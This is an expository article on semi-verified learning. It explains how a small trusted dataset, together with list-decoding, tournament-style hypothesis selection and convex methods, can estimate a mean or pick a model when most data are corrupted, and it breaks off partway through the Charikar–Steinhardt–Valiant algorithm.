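# Semi-verified learning: using a small trusted dataset when most of the data are corrupted

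## The problem: mostly bad data and a few verified examples

Semi-verified learning is a problem in statistics and machine-learning theory in which a learner must get one accurate answer from a large dataset that is mostly wrong and a small one that somebody has checked. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) named and formally defined the problem. Its motivating examples were crowdsourced datasets and readings from unreliable sensors, where nobody can vouch for most of the data but a person can check a few items by hand. Security was another motivation, since an attacker may control part of the data on which a system trains.

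A camera with 10,000 pixels takes many pictures of one fixed scene. Each picture is a list of 10,000 brightness values, or a point in a space of d = 10,000 dimensions. Sensor noise shifts every pixel a little each time. The *distribution* describes how likely each noisy picture is. Its *mean* is the average over endlessly many pictures, which here is the scene without the noise. Its *covariance* describes how widely the pictures scatter around the mean in each direction, and which pixels have noise that tends to vary together. In the simplest case, the noise in each pixel is independent of the others and has typical size σ (the standard deviation). The *error* of an estimate of the mean is its straight-line distance from the true mean across all 10,000 coordinates.

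In the semi-verified model, the learner receives n untrusted points and a much smaller number k of verified points, all of which come from the distribution of interest. Of the untrusted points, αn come independently from that distribution, but the learner does not know which ones. The clean fraction α may be far below one half. The other (1 − α)n points are arbitrary. If the data are pictures, for example, these points might be pictures of some other scene, static, or forgeries by someone who has studied the clean pictures.

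The definition is modelled on semi-supervised learning, in which a learner has many unlabelled examples and a few that a person has labelled. Researchers there ask whether the unlabelled examples reduce the number of labels a learner needs. Charikar and colleagues ask whether untrusted data can likewise reduce the number of verified points a learner needs. They note that it can't without some assumption about the untrusted data, which could be pure noise, so they assume that a fraction α of it is real. The analogy slightly understates the difficulty, because an unlabelled example is only incomplete, whereas someone may have planted an untrusted point to mislead the learner.

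### Why untrusted data alone cannot settle the answer

When only a small minority of the points are bad, some old methods still work. In one dimension, the median gives a good estimate of the mean, while a single extreme value can move the average arbitrarily far. University of Washington's *Lecture 1* (2025) derives a guarantee for Gaussian data with standard deviation σ. If an adversary adds a small fraction ε of bad points, then with enough data the median is within about 2.5εσ of the true mean. At ε = 1/2 the guarantee fails, and no other estimator can provide one.

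The reason is that two opposite accounts can fit the same data equally well. Suppose half the pictures show scene A and half show scene B, with the same noise. Scene A could be the true one and the B pictures added by somebody, or the other way round. University of Washington's *Lecture 9* (2025) gives a mathematical version, with one Gaussian cluster centred at μ and an equal one at −μ. As μ grows, any single answer must be very wrong under at least one of the two accounts. More data would not help. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, note that even a learner who knew the exact distribution of the whole corrupted dataset could not tell which cluster was the right one.

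A smaller α allows more fake clusters. At α = 0.1, the dataset can hold ten clusters of equal size, nine of them fake, and the true mean could be the centre of any of them. A learner that may give several answers therefore needs to give at least ten. The University of Washington lecture proves the general version by placing 1/α equal clusters at μ, 2μ, 3μ and so on. With fewer than 1/α candidates (rounded down), at least one cluster has no candidate near it, and the error can be arbitrarily large.

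A list of about that length is also enough. The same lecture shows by a counting argument that an adversary cannot arrange the bad points so that thousands of very different answers all look plausible. Suppose n = 10,000 and α = 0.1, so that 1,000 points are clean. Suppose also that we collect non-overlapping groups of 500 points until no more can be added, where every group must be tight, meaning that no sizeable part of it has an average far from the average of the whole group.

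There can be at most 20 groups, because 20 groups of 500 use up the data. Fewer than about 500 clean points can be left over, because clean points are tight and 500 of them would have formed another group. So at least 500 clean points are in the groups, and some group contains at least 25 of them. Those 25 are a sizeable part of both a tight group and the tight clean set, so their average is near both the group's average and the true mean. That group's average is therefore near the true mean, and the list of at most 20 group averages contains a good answer. (In general the list has at most 2/α entries.) Even with the symmetry, then, the learner can in principle narrow the answer to a short list, although this argument does not give a practical way to find the groups.

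The idea of answering with a list is older than this problem. In 2008, Balcan, Blum and Vempala used it in *A Discriminative Framework for Clustering via Similarity Functions* to sort items into groups, given only a score for how similar each pair is. One example uses documents on baseball, football, theoretical computer science and artificial intelligence. The two sports are somewhat similar, and so are the two branches of computing. Someone who wants exactly three groups might want to merge either the sports or the computing topics, and the scores don't favour either choice. Balcan and colleagues let the algorithm return a few clusterings, at least one of them accurate, and leave the choice to an expert or a separate testing step. They took the idea from coding theory, where a decoder given a badly damaged message may return several candidates instead of one.

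Charikar and colleagues extended this idea to datasets in which most of the data are bad. They call a problem (m, ε) list-decodably solvable if an efficient algorithm can output at most m answers, at least one of which is within error ε of the truth. The verified points then replace Balcan's expert as the way to choose among these answers.

### Adding bad points and removing good ones

The damage an adversary can do depends partly on whether it can also remove good points. Suppose the distribution of interest is uniform over the whole numbers from 1 to 10, with mean 5.5, and three in ten data points are clean.

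Under *additive contamination*, the clean numbers might be 2, 6 and 9, and the adversary might add seven copies of 40. The clean numbers are still an ordinary random sample, so a learner who could pick them out could use their average, 5.7, to estimate the true mean.

Under *strong contamination*, the adversary sees all the data before choosing what to replace. Suppose the ten numbers drawn are 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and the adversary replaces all but 1, 2 and 2. The three remaining genuine numbers average 1.7, so a learner who identified every one of them would still get the mean badly wrong.

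Diakonikolas and Kane formally define strong contamination for a corrupted minority: the adversary inspects the sample, removes up to a fraction ε of the points and replaces them with any others. They contrast this with the statistician Peter Huber's older model, in which the adversary only adds points and chooses them without seeing the clean ones. *Learning from Untrusted Data* uses an intermediate model, in which the adversary sees the clean points before choosing the bad ones but cannot remove any. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) points out that strong contamination also covers clean data whose distribution differs slightly from the one the statistician assumed, so the model is useful even when there is no attacker.

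The sources disagree a little on how much the distinction matters. The University of Washington lecture treats it as having almost no effect on the achievable guarantees. Charikar and colleagues calculate that their error bounds worsen by at most a factor of 1/√α if the adversary may replace clean points. That factor is only 1.15 at α = 3/4, but it is 10 at α = 0.01. The distinction matters more when the goal is high accuracy, because a strong adversary can leave behind a slice of the clean distribution with probability α. Chen and colleagues observe that such a slice can have very different statistics from the whole distribution.

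### The error to beat

A learner with k verified points always has the option of averaging them and throwing the rest away. Each coordinate of that average is off by about σ/√k. The squared errors add up over d coordinates to σ²d/k, so the distance from the true mean is about

σ√(d/k).

This is the trusted-only baseline. Diakonikolas and Kane note that for Gaussian data with equal, independent noise in every coordinate, no method that uses only the k points can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

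In the camera example, d = 10,000. If someone has verified k = 14 pictures, the baseline error is σ√(10,000/14), or about 27σ. Spread evenly over the pixels, that is only 0.27σ each, but two Gaussian clouds with centres 27σ apart have practically no overlap, so the estimate is useless as a description of where the pictures lie. Reducing the error to σ by verification alone would take 10,000 verified pictures. The error is this large because d is large. In one dimension, 14 verified points would give an error of 0.27σ, and there would be little reason to use untrusted data.

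Suppose there are also a million untrusted pictures, of which a tenth are clean. If someone identified the 100,000 clean ones, their average would be within about 0.32σ of the truth. No method can fully match that accuracy without this help, but list-decoding can achieve an error that does not depend on d. For lists whose length is polynomial in 1/α, Diakonikolas and Kane report that the best possible error of the best candidate is proportional to √log(1/α) for such Gaussians, and to 1/√α when one knows only that the scatter is bounded in every direction. At α = 0.1, the second error is about 3.2σ times a constant, which is well below 27σ even if the constant is fairly large.

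The untrusted data do not always help. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade, 2025) studies a more general model in which each point has its own known probability of being corrupt. Semi-verified learning is the special case in which a few points have probability zero and all the others have a probability near one. For distributions known only to lie inside a ball of radius r, the paper finds that the best estimator, up to constant factors, ignores every point whose corruption rate is above a threshold. In the semi-verified case, the paper's formula gives a threshold of zero, so the estimator averages the k verified points and discards the rest, with an error of about r/√k.

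This is consistent with the camera example. The distributions that make their problem hard vary only along a single line, so a high dimension gives the untrusted data no advantage. The untrusted data have an advantage when the clean points vary modestly in each of very many directions, because those small variations add up to a large error in an average of only a few points.

### From verified points to a list, and from a list to one answer

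Charikar and colleagues point out that a method for semi-verified learning yields a method for list-decodable learning, and vice versa. List-decodable learning uses no verified data and returns several answers, whereas semi-verified learning uses some verified data to return one.

A learner with no verified points can still use a method that needs k of them. It draws k points at random from the untrusted data and runs the method as if they were verified. All k are clean with probability about α^k, so the learner repeats this about (1/α)^k times and keeps every answer. Most of the answers are worthless, but at least one draw probably contained only clean points, and the answer from that draw is good.

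With α = 0.1 and k = 3, a random triple is entirely clean one time in a thousand. A thousand triples include at least one clean triple with probability 63%, and about 4,600 triples raise that to 99%. The result is a usable list of a few thousand candidates. With k = 14, the same approach would need around 10¹⁴ guesses, so the reduction is practical only for methods that need very few verified points. It also assumes additive contamination. If the adversary has selectively removed clean points, a triple drawn from the remaining clean points need not be representative, so there is no reason to expect the method to work on it.

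Some actual algorithms guess in this way, using plain averages. An appendix to *First Order Stochastic Optimization with Oblivious Noise* (2024) estimates a mean by drawing about (1/α)^(2/η²) sets of 1/η² points each and listing the average of each set. Under that paper's assumptions on the noise, a set of only clean points has an average within roughly ησ of the true mean. Greater accuracy requires many more draws. For η = 1/2, each set has only four points, but at α = 0.1 the number of draws is already about 100 million. Some of this growth is unavoidable, since the length of any list containing an answer that accurate must grow exponentially in 1/η.

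Conversely, a learner with a list of m candidates can pick out a good one using about log m verified points. Each verified point cuts by roughly a constant factor the chance that a given bad candidate still looks better than the good one. To rule out the m − 1 other candidates, the learner must push that chance well below 1/m. This takes a number of points that grows like log m, so doubling the list adds only a fixed number.

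The constant depends on how fine a distinction the learner has to make. Chen and colleagues need on the order of (log m)/ε² verified points to estimate the mean of a Gaussian with σ = 1 to within ε. *Boosting with List-Decodable Codes* (2026) uses the same step to choose among candidate classifiers, and there (log m)/ε labelled examples are enough for an error rate of about ε. Neither expression contains d, so there can be far fewer verified points than dimensions.

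Applying the two reductions in sequence takes few extra verified points but many runs of the original method. A method that needs k verified points yields (1/α)^k candidates, and choosing among them takes about k log(1/α) verified points. For α = 0.1 and k = 3, that is about 7 verified points, up to a constant, instead of 3, and the learner has to run the method a thousand times or more.

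## Choosing one answer from a list with a few trusted examples

Once a learner has turned its untrusted data into a list of m candidates, it has to pick one. Statisticians call this task *hypothesis selection*. The goal is to use samples from the true distribution to return an answer nearly as good as the best one on a finite list. In the semi-verified problem, the samples are the k trusted points.

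### The lowest average loss

Suppose the candidates are 20 spam filters, each trained on a different part of an untrusted mail archive, and a person has checked a few hundred messages by hand. A filter's *loss* on a message is 1 if it misclassifies the message and 0 otherwise. Its true loss is its error rate over all the mail it might receive. The simplest rule is to run every filter on the hand-checked messages and keep the one with the lowest average loss.

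The rule goes badly wrong only if some filter's trusted average is far from its true loss. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of that. It states that the average of k independent losses, each between 0 and 1, differs from the true mean by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−2kt²). That takes care of one filter. For all m of them, the union bound applies: the chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, here 2m·e^(−2kt²). Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for k gives

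k = log(2m/δ) / (2t²),

where log is the natural logarithm. With that many trusted messages, every filter's average is probably within t of its true loss. The chosen filter's average is no higher than the best filter's, and each of the two averages can mislead by at most t, so the chosen filter's true loss is at most 2t above the best.

For 20 filters, a 5% failure probability and t = 0.1, the formula gives 335 trusted messages. For 1,000 filters it gives 530. A list fifty times as long needs only about 200 more messages because m appears only inside the logarithm. Greater accuracy requires many more messages, since halving t to 0.05 quadruples the requirement, to 1,337 for 20 filters.

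### A tournament between candidate means

When the candidates are estimates of a mean, the natural loss is the squared distance to a data point. This loss has no upper limit, so the argument above does not apply. The natural rule is still to choose the candidate nearest to the average of the trusted points.

The obvious proof that this works gives a weak error bound. Let ε be the error of the best candidate. The trusted average is about √(d/k) from the true mean (taking σ = 1), so by the triangle inequality the chosen candidate has an error of at most ε + 2√(d/k). In the camera example, with 10,000 pixels and 14 verified pictures, the second term is about 53. The trusted average alone has an error of about 27, so this argument guarantees less accuracy with the list than without it.

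But most of the error in the trusted average has no bearing on the choice. When a learner compares two candidates, all that matters is where the average falls along the line joining them, and along any one fixed line the average is off by only about 1/√k, however large d is. A tournament uses this fact:

1. For every pair of candidates, project the trusted average onto the line through them. The candidate nearer to the projection wins.
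2. For every candidate, find the most distant of the candidates that beat it and record the distance (zero if it is undefeated).
3. Output the candidate whose recorded distance is smallest.

A good candidate can easily lose to a close neighbour, but this is harmless because the neighbour is about as good. Losing to a distant candidate is a much worse sign. *Robust mean estimation under star-shaped constraints with heavy-tailed noise* (2026) uses a tournament of this kind and traces the idea to Le Cam (1973) and Birgé (1980).

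To prove the rule works, let b be the best candidate, at distance ε from the true mean μ. Suppose the projected average is within τ of the projection of μ on each of the m − 1 lines joining b to another candidate.

Then b loses only to candidates within 2(ε + τ) of it. Projecting never increases distances, so the projection of μ is within ε of b, and the projected average is within ε + τ of b. If b loses to some candidate j, the projected average is at least halfway from b to j, so j is at most 2(ε + τ) from b.

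The output c is also at most 2(ε + τ) from b. If c beat b, this follows from the last paragraph. If b beat c, the distance between them is at most the distance recorded for c. Since c had the smallest recorded distance, this is at most the distance recorded for b, which is at most 2(ε + τ).

Adding the distance from b to μ, the error of c is at most

2(ε + τ) + ε = 3ε + 2τ.

The dimension does not appear anywhere. The proof needs accurate projections only on the lines through b. The learner does not know which lines those are and does not need to know.

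### How many trusted points the tournament needs

For Gaussian data with unit covariance, the trusted average projected onto a fixed line is itself Gaussian, with variance 1/k. It is off by more than τ with probability at most 2e^(−kτ²/2). With fewer than m lines to cover, the union bound gives

k ≥ 2 log(2m/δ) / τ².

Take 20 candidates, a 5% chance of failure and τ = 1. The right-hand side is 13.4, so 14 trusted points suffice, whether the data have ten dimensions or ten million. For 1,000 candidates, 22 suffice. (These numbers are slightly wasteful. Only errors in the direction of the rival can hurt b, and with the exact Gaussian tail the requirements fall to 8 and 16.)

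Even very long lists need few trusted points. The 4,600 candidates produced by guessing triples of clean points at α = 0.1 would need 25 trusted points, and a list of 10¹⁴ candidates would need only 72. Computing time therefore usually limits the length of the list well before the supply of trusted points does.

The tournament outputs the candidate nearest to the trusted average. Each match projects the average onto the line through two candidates, which subtracts the same amount from both squared distances, so the nearer candidate wins. The nearest candidate overall therefore wins all its matches. This means the simple rule of choosing the nearest candidate has the same guarantee as the tournament, although the obvious proof for that rule gives a weaker one.

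For an undefeated winner, the error bound also improves to ε + 2τ, without the earlier factor of 3. Let b be at 0 on the line and c at D, and let p be the position of the projection of μ. By Pythagoras, the squared error of c exceeds that of b by (D − p)² − p² = D(D − 2p). Since c won, the projected average is at least D/2, so p is at least D/2 − τ and the excess is at most 2Dτ. Since D ≤ 2(ε + τ), the squared error of c is at most ε² + 4ετ + 4τ² = (ε + 2τ)².

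The general rule is still needed when the matches do not all depend on one average. To limit the effect of outliers, a learner might use the median of the projected trusted points. A candidate then beats its rival if most of the trusted points are nearer to it. These majorities can form a cycle. Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and three trusted points. The first point is nearest to A, then B, then C; the second is nearest to B, then C, then A; and the third is nearest to C, then A, then B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. No candidate is undefeated, but the rule still gives an answer, and the proof of the 3ε + 2τ bound still holds, with τ now the error of the medians.

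Chen and colleagues use a variant that compares only candidates at least 4ε apart and outputs any candidate that wins all its matches, with an error of at most 8ε. This requires knowing ε, whereas the rule of picking the smallest recorded distance does not. *Entangled Mean Estimation in High-Dimensions* (2025) makes the same pairwise comparisons to choose among about 1/α sampled points. The paper notes that list-decoding algorithms already contain tournaments, but those only have to shorten the list without losing every good estimate, which is easier than choosing a single winner.

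### Selection against the trusted-only baseline

Suppose the list for the camera has 20 candidates and the best has error ε = 3. With 14 verified pictures and τ = 1, the selected candidate has an error of at most 5 with 95% probability (the general bound of 3ε + 2τ would give 11). Averaging the same 14 pictures instead gives an error of about 27.

Averaging the trusted points is sometimes better than selecting from the list. The average has a smaller error in lower dimensions. With 14 points, its error would be about 5 in 350 dimensions, which matches the guarantee for selecting from this list. In fewer dimensions, the learner has a better guarantee from ignoring the list. The average also keeps improving as people verify more pictures, while the guarantee for selection never falls below ε. In 10,000 dimensions, the two become equal at about 3.2, with about 950 verified pictures.

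### Candidates that are whole distributions

Some lists contain complete distributions, such as rival models of how often a machine produces each kind of fault. A common measure of their error is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome.

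*The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation* (Bousquet, Kane and Moran, 2019) explains why we can't choose a candidate by estimating each one's distance from the truth and taking the smallest. The number of samples needed grows with the number of possible outcomes, so no finite number is enough for real-valued data. For example, consider the event "the outcome is one of the k values in the trusted sample". All the trusted samples fall in this event, but any continuous candidate gives it probability zero, so a naive measurement puts every continuous candidate at the maximum distance from the data.

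The Scheffé test avoids this by comparing each pair of candidates on a single event. For candidates q₁ and q₂, that event is the *Scheffé set*, the set of outcomes to which q₁ assigns more probability than q₂ does. The test chooses the candidate whose probability for this set is closer to the share of trusted samples that fall in it.

Suppose q₁ is a fair die and q₂ is a loaded die that shows a six half the time and every other number a tenth of the time. The Scheffé set is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, which has probability 0.83 under q₁ and 0.5 under q₂. If 22 of 30 trusted rolls are in the set, the share is 0.73, which is closer to 0.83 than to 0.5, so the fair die wins. The difference between 0.83 and 0.5 is also the total variation distance between the two dice, because no other event has a larger difference in probability. The Scheffé set serves the same purpose here as the line joining two means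 did in the tournament.

The most obvious way to turn these tests into a single answer is to count wins. *Density estimation in linear time* (Mahalanabis and Štefankovič, 2007) restates a theorem of Devroye and Lugosi that if the best candidate is at distance ε from the truth, the candidate with the most wins is within 9ε, plus sampling error. Yatracos's *minimum distance estimate* of 1985, which Devroye and Lugosi developed in their 2001 book, does better. For each candidate, it compares the probability the candidate assigns to each pair's Scheffé set with the share of trusted examples in that set, and it outputs the candidate whose largest discrepancy is smallest. Mahalanabis and Štefankovič show that it is enough to check each candidate on the sets that involve it, which reduces the work from about m³ comparisons to m².

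For the proof, suppose the trusted shares are within τ of the true probabilities on all the Scheffé sets involving the best candidate b. For any event, b's probability is within ε of the true probability, so b's largest discrepancy is at most ε + τ. The output c is the candidate whose largest discrepancy is smallest, so its largest discrepancy is also at most ε + τ. On the Scheffé set of b and c, their probabilities differ by exactly the distance between them. Both probabilities are within ε + τ of the trusted share, so b and c are at most 2(ε + τ) apart. Since b is within ε of the truth, c is within 3ε + 2τ of the truth.

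This is the same expression as for means, and Hoeffding's inequality again gives the sample size, which is 335 trusted samples for 20 candidates, a 5% failure probability and τ = 0.1. Mahalanabis and Štefankovič also prove the factor of 3 for the tournament rule based on the distance from each candidate to the farthest one that beats it, which they call the minimum loss-weight estimate.

Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the minimum distance estimate's bound of 3ε is uninformative once ε reaches 1/3. Two Gaussians with unit covariance are that far apart when their means differ by only 0.86. When the means differ by 3, as in the camera example, the distance is 0.87. In semi-verified learning, lists made from mostly bad data are often this crude. Chen and colleagues observe that for the usual short lists, even the best candidate's distance approaches 1 as α goes to zero. In such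 cases the minimum distance estimate has no useful guarantee, but the tournament of means still gives a usable answer.

### Why the factor is 3, and when it can be 2

Bousquet and colleagues proved that, in general, no method that must return a candidate from the list can do better than a factor of 3 unless its sample size grows with the number of possible outcomes. In *How fast can you find a good hypothesis?*, Aamand, Aliakbarpour and colleagues (2025) repaired a subtle error in the proof.

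Their hard example has a huge number of outcomes, N. Each candidate is nearly uniform, with slightly too much probability on one block of outcomes and slightly too little on another. The true distribution almost matches one candidate, but in each short stretch of that candidate's two blocks, one random outcome has just enough extra or missing probability to bring the stretch's total back to the uniform value. If no two samples fall in the same stretch, the data look perfectly uniform whichever candidate is right. As in the birthday problem, two samples are likely to share a stretch only when the number of samples is comparable to √N (for a fixed list). With fewer, the learner can only guess, and if the right candidate is at distance ε from the truth, all the others are at about 3ε.

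A random guess in this example has an average error of (3 − 2/m)ε, since it is right with probability 1/m. Aamand and colleagues show that no mixture of the candidates can beat this in the worst case, and they give an algorithm that achieves this error for any list. The factor is 2 for two candidates, as Mahalanabis and Štefankovič had found, and quickly approaches 3 as the list grows.

The uniform distribution, however, is within 2ε of the truth in the hard example, and it is neither on the list nor a mixture of distributions on it. Bousquet and colleagues generalise this observation. They look for any distribution q that is at least as close to every candidate as the truth is. Such a q must exist, because the truth meets this condition. The best candidate is within ε of the truth, so q is within ε of that candidate and therefore within 2ε of the truth. No method with a sample size independent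 of N can achieve a factor smaller than 2.

The learner cannot measure the distance from the truth to each candidate, so one of their two methods keeps a lower bound on each distance and raises at least one of these bounds by a fixed amount in every round. No distance exceeds 1, so the process must end. Their methods needed many more samples than Yatracos's, or a number that depended on N. Kale, Shaeiri and Talwar (2026), in *Statistically Optimal and Near Linear Time Hypothesis Selection*, reach factor 2 with on the order of log(m/δ)/τ² samples, the same order as Yatracos's.

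Lowering the factor from 3 to 2 makes the guarantee meaningful for ε up to 1/2 instead of 1/3, but the learner gets a new distribution instead of one of the candidates. Kale and colleagues' output is a normalised average of weighted quantiles of the candidates' probabilities, which is adequate for drawing samples but awkward if the aim is to find out which of 20 known models is right.

### Speed, memory and privacy

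A list of 20 candidates has only 190 pairs, so any of these methods runs instantly. A list of a million candidates has about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, and lists that long arise when the goal is a very accurate list.

Mahalanabis and Štefankovič's method needs only m − 1 tests if the distances between all pairs are known in advance. It tests the two candidates that are furthest apart, deletes the loser, and repeats until one candidate is left. It still achieves factor 3, but it must go through a sorted list of all the pairs. *Maximum Selection and Sorting with Adversarial Comparators* (2016) gave a linear-time method with the weaker guarantee of the Scheffé tournament. *Data Structures for Density Estimation* (2023) achieved linear time with a modified knockout competition, whose factor Aamand and colleagues list as 9.

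In 2024, Maryam Aliakbarpour, Mark Bun and Adam Smith gave the first method that achieves factor 3 with the optimal number of samples and a running time nearly linear in m. According to Aamand and colleagues, the running time grows like m/(δ³τ³), so lowering the failure probability from 50% to 5% multiplies it by 1,000. Running the method several times with a modest success rate and keeping the best result would normally avoid this increase, but here picking the best result is another hypothesis selection problem, which raises the factor from 3 to 9. Aamand and colleagues reduced the running time to about m/(δτ²), but repeating their method has the same problem.

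*Hypothesis Selection via Weighted Medians* (Zou, 2026) gives an algorithm that assigns each candidate a weight and, for any outcome, takes the weighted median of the probabilities that the candidates assign to it. In each round, the algorithm draws one trusted sample and one artificial sample, then raises the weights of the candidates that seem to be on the same side of the median as the truth. At the end, it outputs the candidate that was closest to the medians on average. The running time is proportional to m·log(m/δ)/τ², so it grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks.

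These results are about very long lists, and their "optimal number of samples" ignores constant factors, which matter when trusted points are few. For 20 candidates, a 5% failure probability and an additive error of 0.1, Zou's proof prescribes 320,000 rounds, each using a fresh trusted sample. The minimum distance estimate gives the same guarantee with 1,337 trusted samples. Constants in such proofs are rarely tuned, and Zou's method may work with far fewer samples, but when trusted points are scarce and the list is short, the minimum distance estimate is the sensible choice, even though it is slower.

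Memory is also a constraint when samples arrive in a stream and the learner cannot store them. In 2023, Aliakbarpour, Bun and Smith designed an algorithm for this setting. Aamand and colleagues list it as having factor 3 and near-linear running time if the learner knows the distance of the best candidate in advance. Zou's algorithm also suits a stream because it processes each trusted sample once and stores only a weight and a running average for each candidate.

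Trusted data are often sensitive. A hospital that has checked a few hundred records by hand may not want the selected model to reveal anything about any one patient. *Differential privacy* formally guarantees that changing one record changes the probability of any output only slightly. *Nearly-Linear Time Private Hypothesis Selection with the Optimal Approximation Factor* (Aliakbarpour, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives a private method with factor 3 that runs in near-linear time, whereas earlier private methods took quadratic time. The number of samples rises from order log m to a power of log m. In the stricter *local* version, nobody holds the raw records, and each person adds noise to an answer before sending it. It is then important to ask participants few questions, and *Query-Efficient Locally Private Hypothesis Selection via the Scheffe Graph* (2025) reduces the number by using overlaps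 between the Scheffé sets of different pairs.

### Where selection stops working

The selected answer cannot be more accurate than the best candidate on the list. If every candidate mean is at least 10 from the true mean, the selected one will be too, even with a million trusted points. Any improvement has to come from a further step.

The learner may not notice that the whole list is bad. For distributions in general, Aamand and colleagues point out that even roughly estimating the distance to the best candidate takes more samples as the number of possible outcomes grows. Gaussian means with known covariance are an exception. The squared distance from the trusted average to a candidate exceeds the candidate's squared error by d/k on average, so the learner can subtract d/k to estimate the squared error. With k = 14 pictures and d = 10,000 pixels, this estimate fluctuates by about 10 when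 the candidate is nearly right. The learner could therefore clearly detect an error of 10, whose square is 100, but could not tell an error of 3, whose square is 9, from no error at all.

No method can avoid the log m factor in general. Aamand and colleagues give a standard example in which the outcomes come in pairs, and each candidate makes one outcome in every pair slightly more likely than the other. With r pairs there are m = 2^r candidates, one for each pattern of favored outcomes. Each sample falls in one pair and gives very little information about which outcome is favored there, so finding the favored outcome takes about 1/τ² samples from that pair. Getting most of the pattern right therefore takes about r/τ² samples in total, which is proportional to (log m)/τ². This holds even for methods that may give an answer outside the list.

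The lower bound doesn't apply to some lists with enough structure. If a thousand candidate means lie on one line, every match uses the same projection, so the union bound covers only one event and the number of trusted points required falls from 22 to 8. Mahalanabis and Štefankovič construct a less obvious example, with exponentially many distributions, in which the Scheffé sets involving any one candidate are very simple, although the collection of all the sets is complicated.

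The list must not depend on the trusted points used for choosing, and this is the easiest condition to break by accident. All the calculations above assume that the candidates are fixed before the trusted points are drawn. Suppose a learner adds the average of the 14 verified pictures to the list as a safe fallback. This candidate is the trusted average, so no other candidate can be nearer to it, and it wins every match. The tournament then returns an answer with error 27, even if another candidate is exactly right. The lines through the new candidate point in the direction in which the average of the 14 pictures happens to be off, and in that direction the error is √(d/k) rather than 1/√k.

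A spam filter that has memorised the trusted messages causes the same problem, since it makes no mistakes on them. The problem also arises when a researcher sees which filter won, retrains the others accordingly and compares them again on the same messages. Bousquet and colleagues had a similar problem because each question in their round-by-round method depends on the answers to earlier ones, and they needed special data-reuse techniques to control it. Kale and colleagues avoid the problem by using each sample only once.

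The usual remedy is to split the trusted set. With 28 verified pictures, a learner can use 14 to help build the list and the other 14 to choose from it, and the guarantee for 20 candidates then holds as stated. If the list is built from untrusted data alone, the learner doesn't need to split the trusted set, as long as whoever planted the bad points did not know the trusted ones.

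## Estimating a mean when most points are arbitrary

The counting argument shows that a short list of good candidates exists, but it gives no practical way to compute one. Charikar and colleagues found the first efficient algorithm for estimating a mean when most of the points are arbitrary. It uses the untrusted data to shrink the set of plausible answers to a small ellipse. For means, repeated runs turn the ellipse into a short list. For some other problems, a single verified point is enough to pick an answer from the ellipse.

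The algorithm applies whenever a learner wants a parameter vector w with a low average loss and the losses are convex (bowl-shaped). Each data point i has a loss f_i(w), which measures how badly w fits it. In mean estimation, this is half the squared distance, f_i(w) = ½‖w − x_i‖². The average loss over the distribution of interest is f̄(w), and w* is the vector that minimises it. The *excess loss* of w is f̄(w) − f̄(w*). In mean estimation, w* is the true mean μ and the excess loss is ½‖w − μ‖².

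The learner needs a bound r, set in advance, on the distance between w* and the origin. In the camera example, suppose a typical pixel has brightness 10σ. With 10,000 pixels, the scene is 1,000σ from an all-black picture, so r = 1,000σ. As before, a tenth of the million untrusted pictures are clean.

### A separate vector for every point

The usual way to fit data is to choose one w that minimises the sum of all the losses, but a single forged point can drag that w a long way. Charikar and colleagues instead give every point its own vector w_i. The algorithm chooses all the vectors together to minimise

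Σ c_i f_i(w_i) + λ tr(Y),

where every w_i must lie inside an ellipse centred on the origin, and the matrix Y describes the shape of that ellipse. (In symbols, the condition is w_i w_iᵀ ⪯ Y.) The trace tr(Y) is the sum of the squared half-lengths of the ellipse's axes. The weights c_i all start at 1, and the algorithm later lowers them for suspected outliers.

Without the penalty λ tr(Y), every vector would equal its own data point and the learner would learn nothing. With the penalty, lengthening an axis of the ellipse is worthwhile only if it lowers the total loss by more than it raises the penalty, which usually means that many points lie in roughly that direction. The forged points can affect the clean points' vectors only by changing the shape of the ellipse.

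### How S measures the clean data

The right size for the penalty depends on how noisy the clean points are. Charikar and colleagues measure this with a quantity S, defined through the gradients of the losses. The gradient ∇f_i(w) is the vector that points in the direction in which f_i rises fastest, with a length equal to the slope. The definition is

S = max over w of (1/√(αn)) · ‖[∇f_i(w) − ∇f̄(w)] for clean i‖_op.

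The matrix in brackets has one column for each clean point, and its operator norm ‖·‖_op is its largest singular value. S is thus the root-mean-square size of the gradient noise in the noisiest direction.

For mean estimation, the gradient is w − x_i, so it deviates from the average gradient by μ − x_i, whatever w is. S is therefore the typical scatter of the clean points along the direction in which they vary most. It approaches σ as the number of clean points grows, and is about 1.3σ with 100,000 clean pictures. Each picture is about 100σ from the scene, because its noise adds up over all 10,000 directions. The algorithm works well in high dimensions because its error depends on S, not on this total distance.

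A small S also keeps the average of any large subset of the clean points close to the true mean. If the subset contains a share β of the clean points, its average is within S/√β of the true mean. The counting argument needed a similar property. Checking every subset directly would take exponential time, but a largest singular value can be computed quickly.

A few extreme clean points can make S large when the distribution has heavy tails, so Charikar and colleagues count those points as bad. If the variance is at most σ² in every direction and there are at least d clean points, then with high probability some subset containing at least half of the clean points has S below 5σ.

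The learner must supply α, r and a bound on S, because the algorithm sets λ = √(8α)·nS/r. The learner can safely set α below the true clean fraction, but the error bounds are then weaker.

### Why bad points have little influence or become visible

Rounding S to σ, the camera example has λ ≈ 894. To see what this penalty does, ignore noise for a moment and suppose that m identical pictures are 1,000σ from the origin, in a direction perpendicular to all the others. Stretching the ellipse by a in their direction costs λa² and reduces their total loss to m(1,000σ − a)²/2. The best choice is

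a = 1,000σ · m/(m + 2λ).

For the 100,000 clean pictures, a is 982σ, so their vectors nearly reach the scene. For a single forged picture, a is only 0.6σ.

Noise also barely stretches the ellipse, because it points in a different direction in every picture. If all million pictures were pure noise, each about 100σ long, the best ellipse would be a ball of radius 5.3σ, so each vector would cover only about a twentieth of the distance to its picture.

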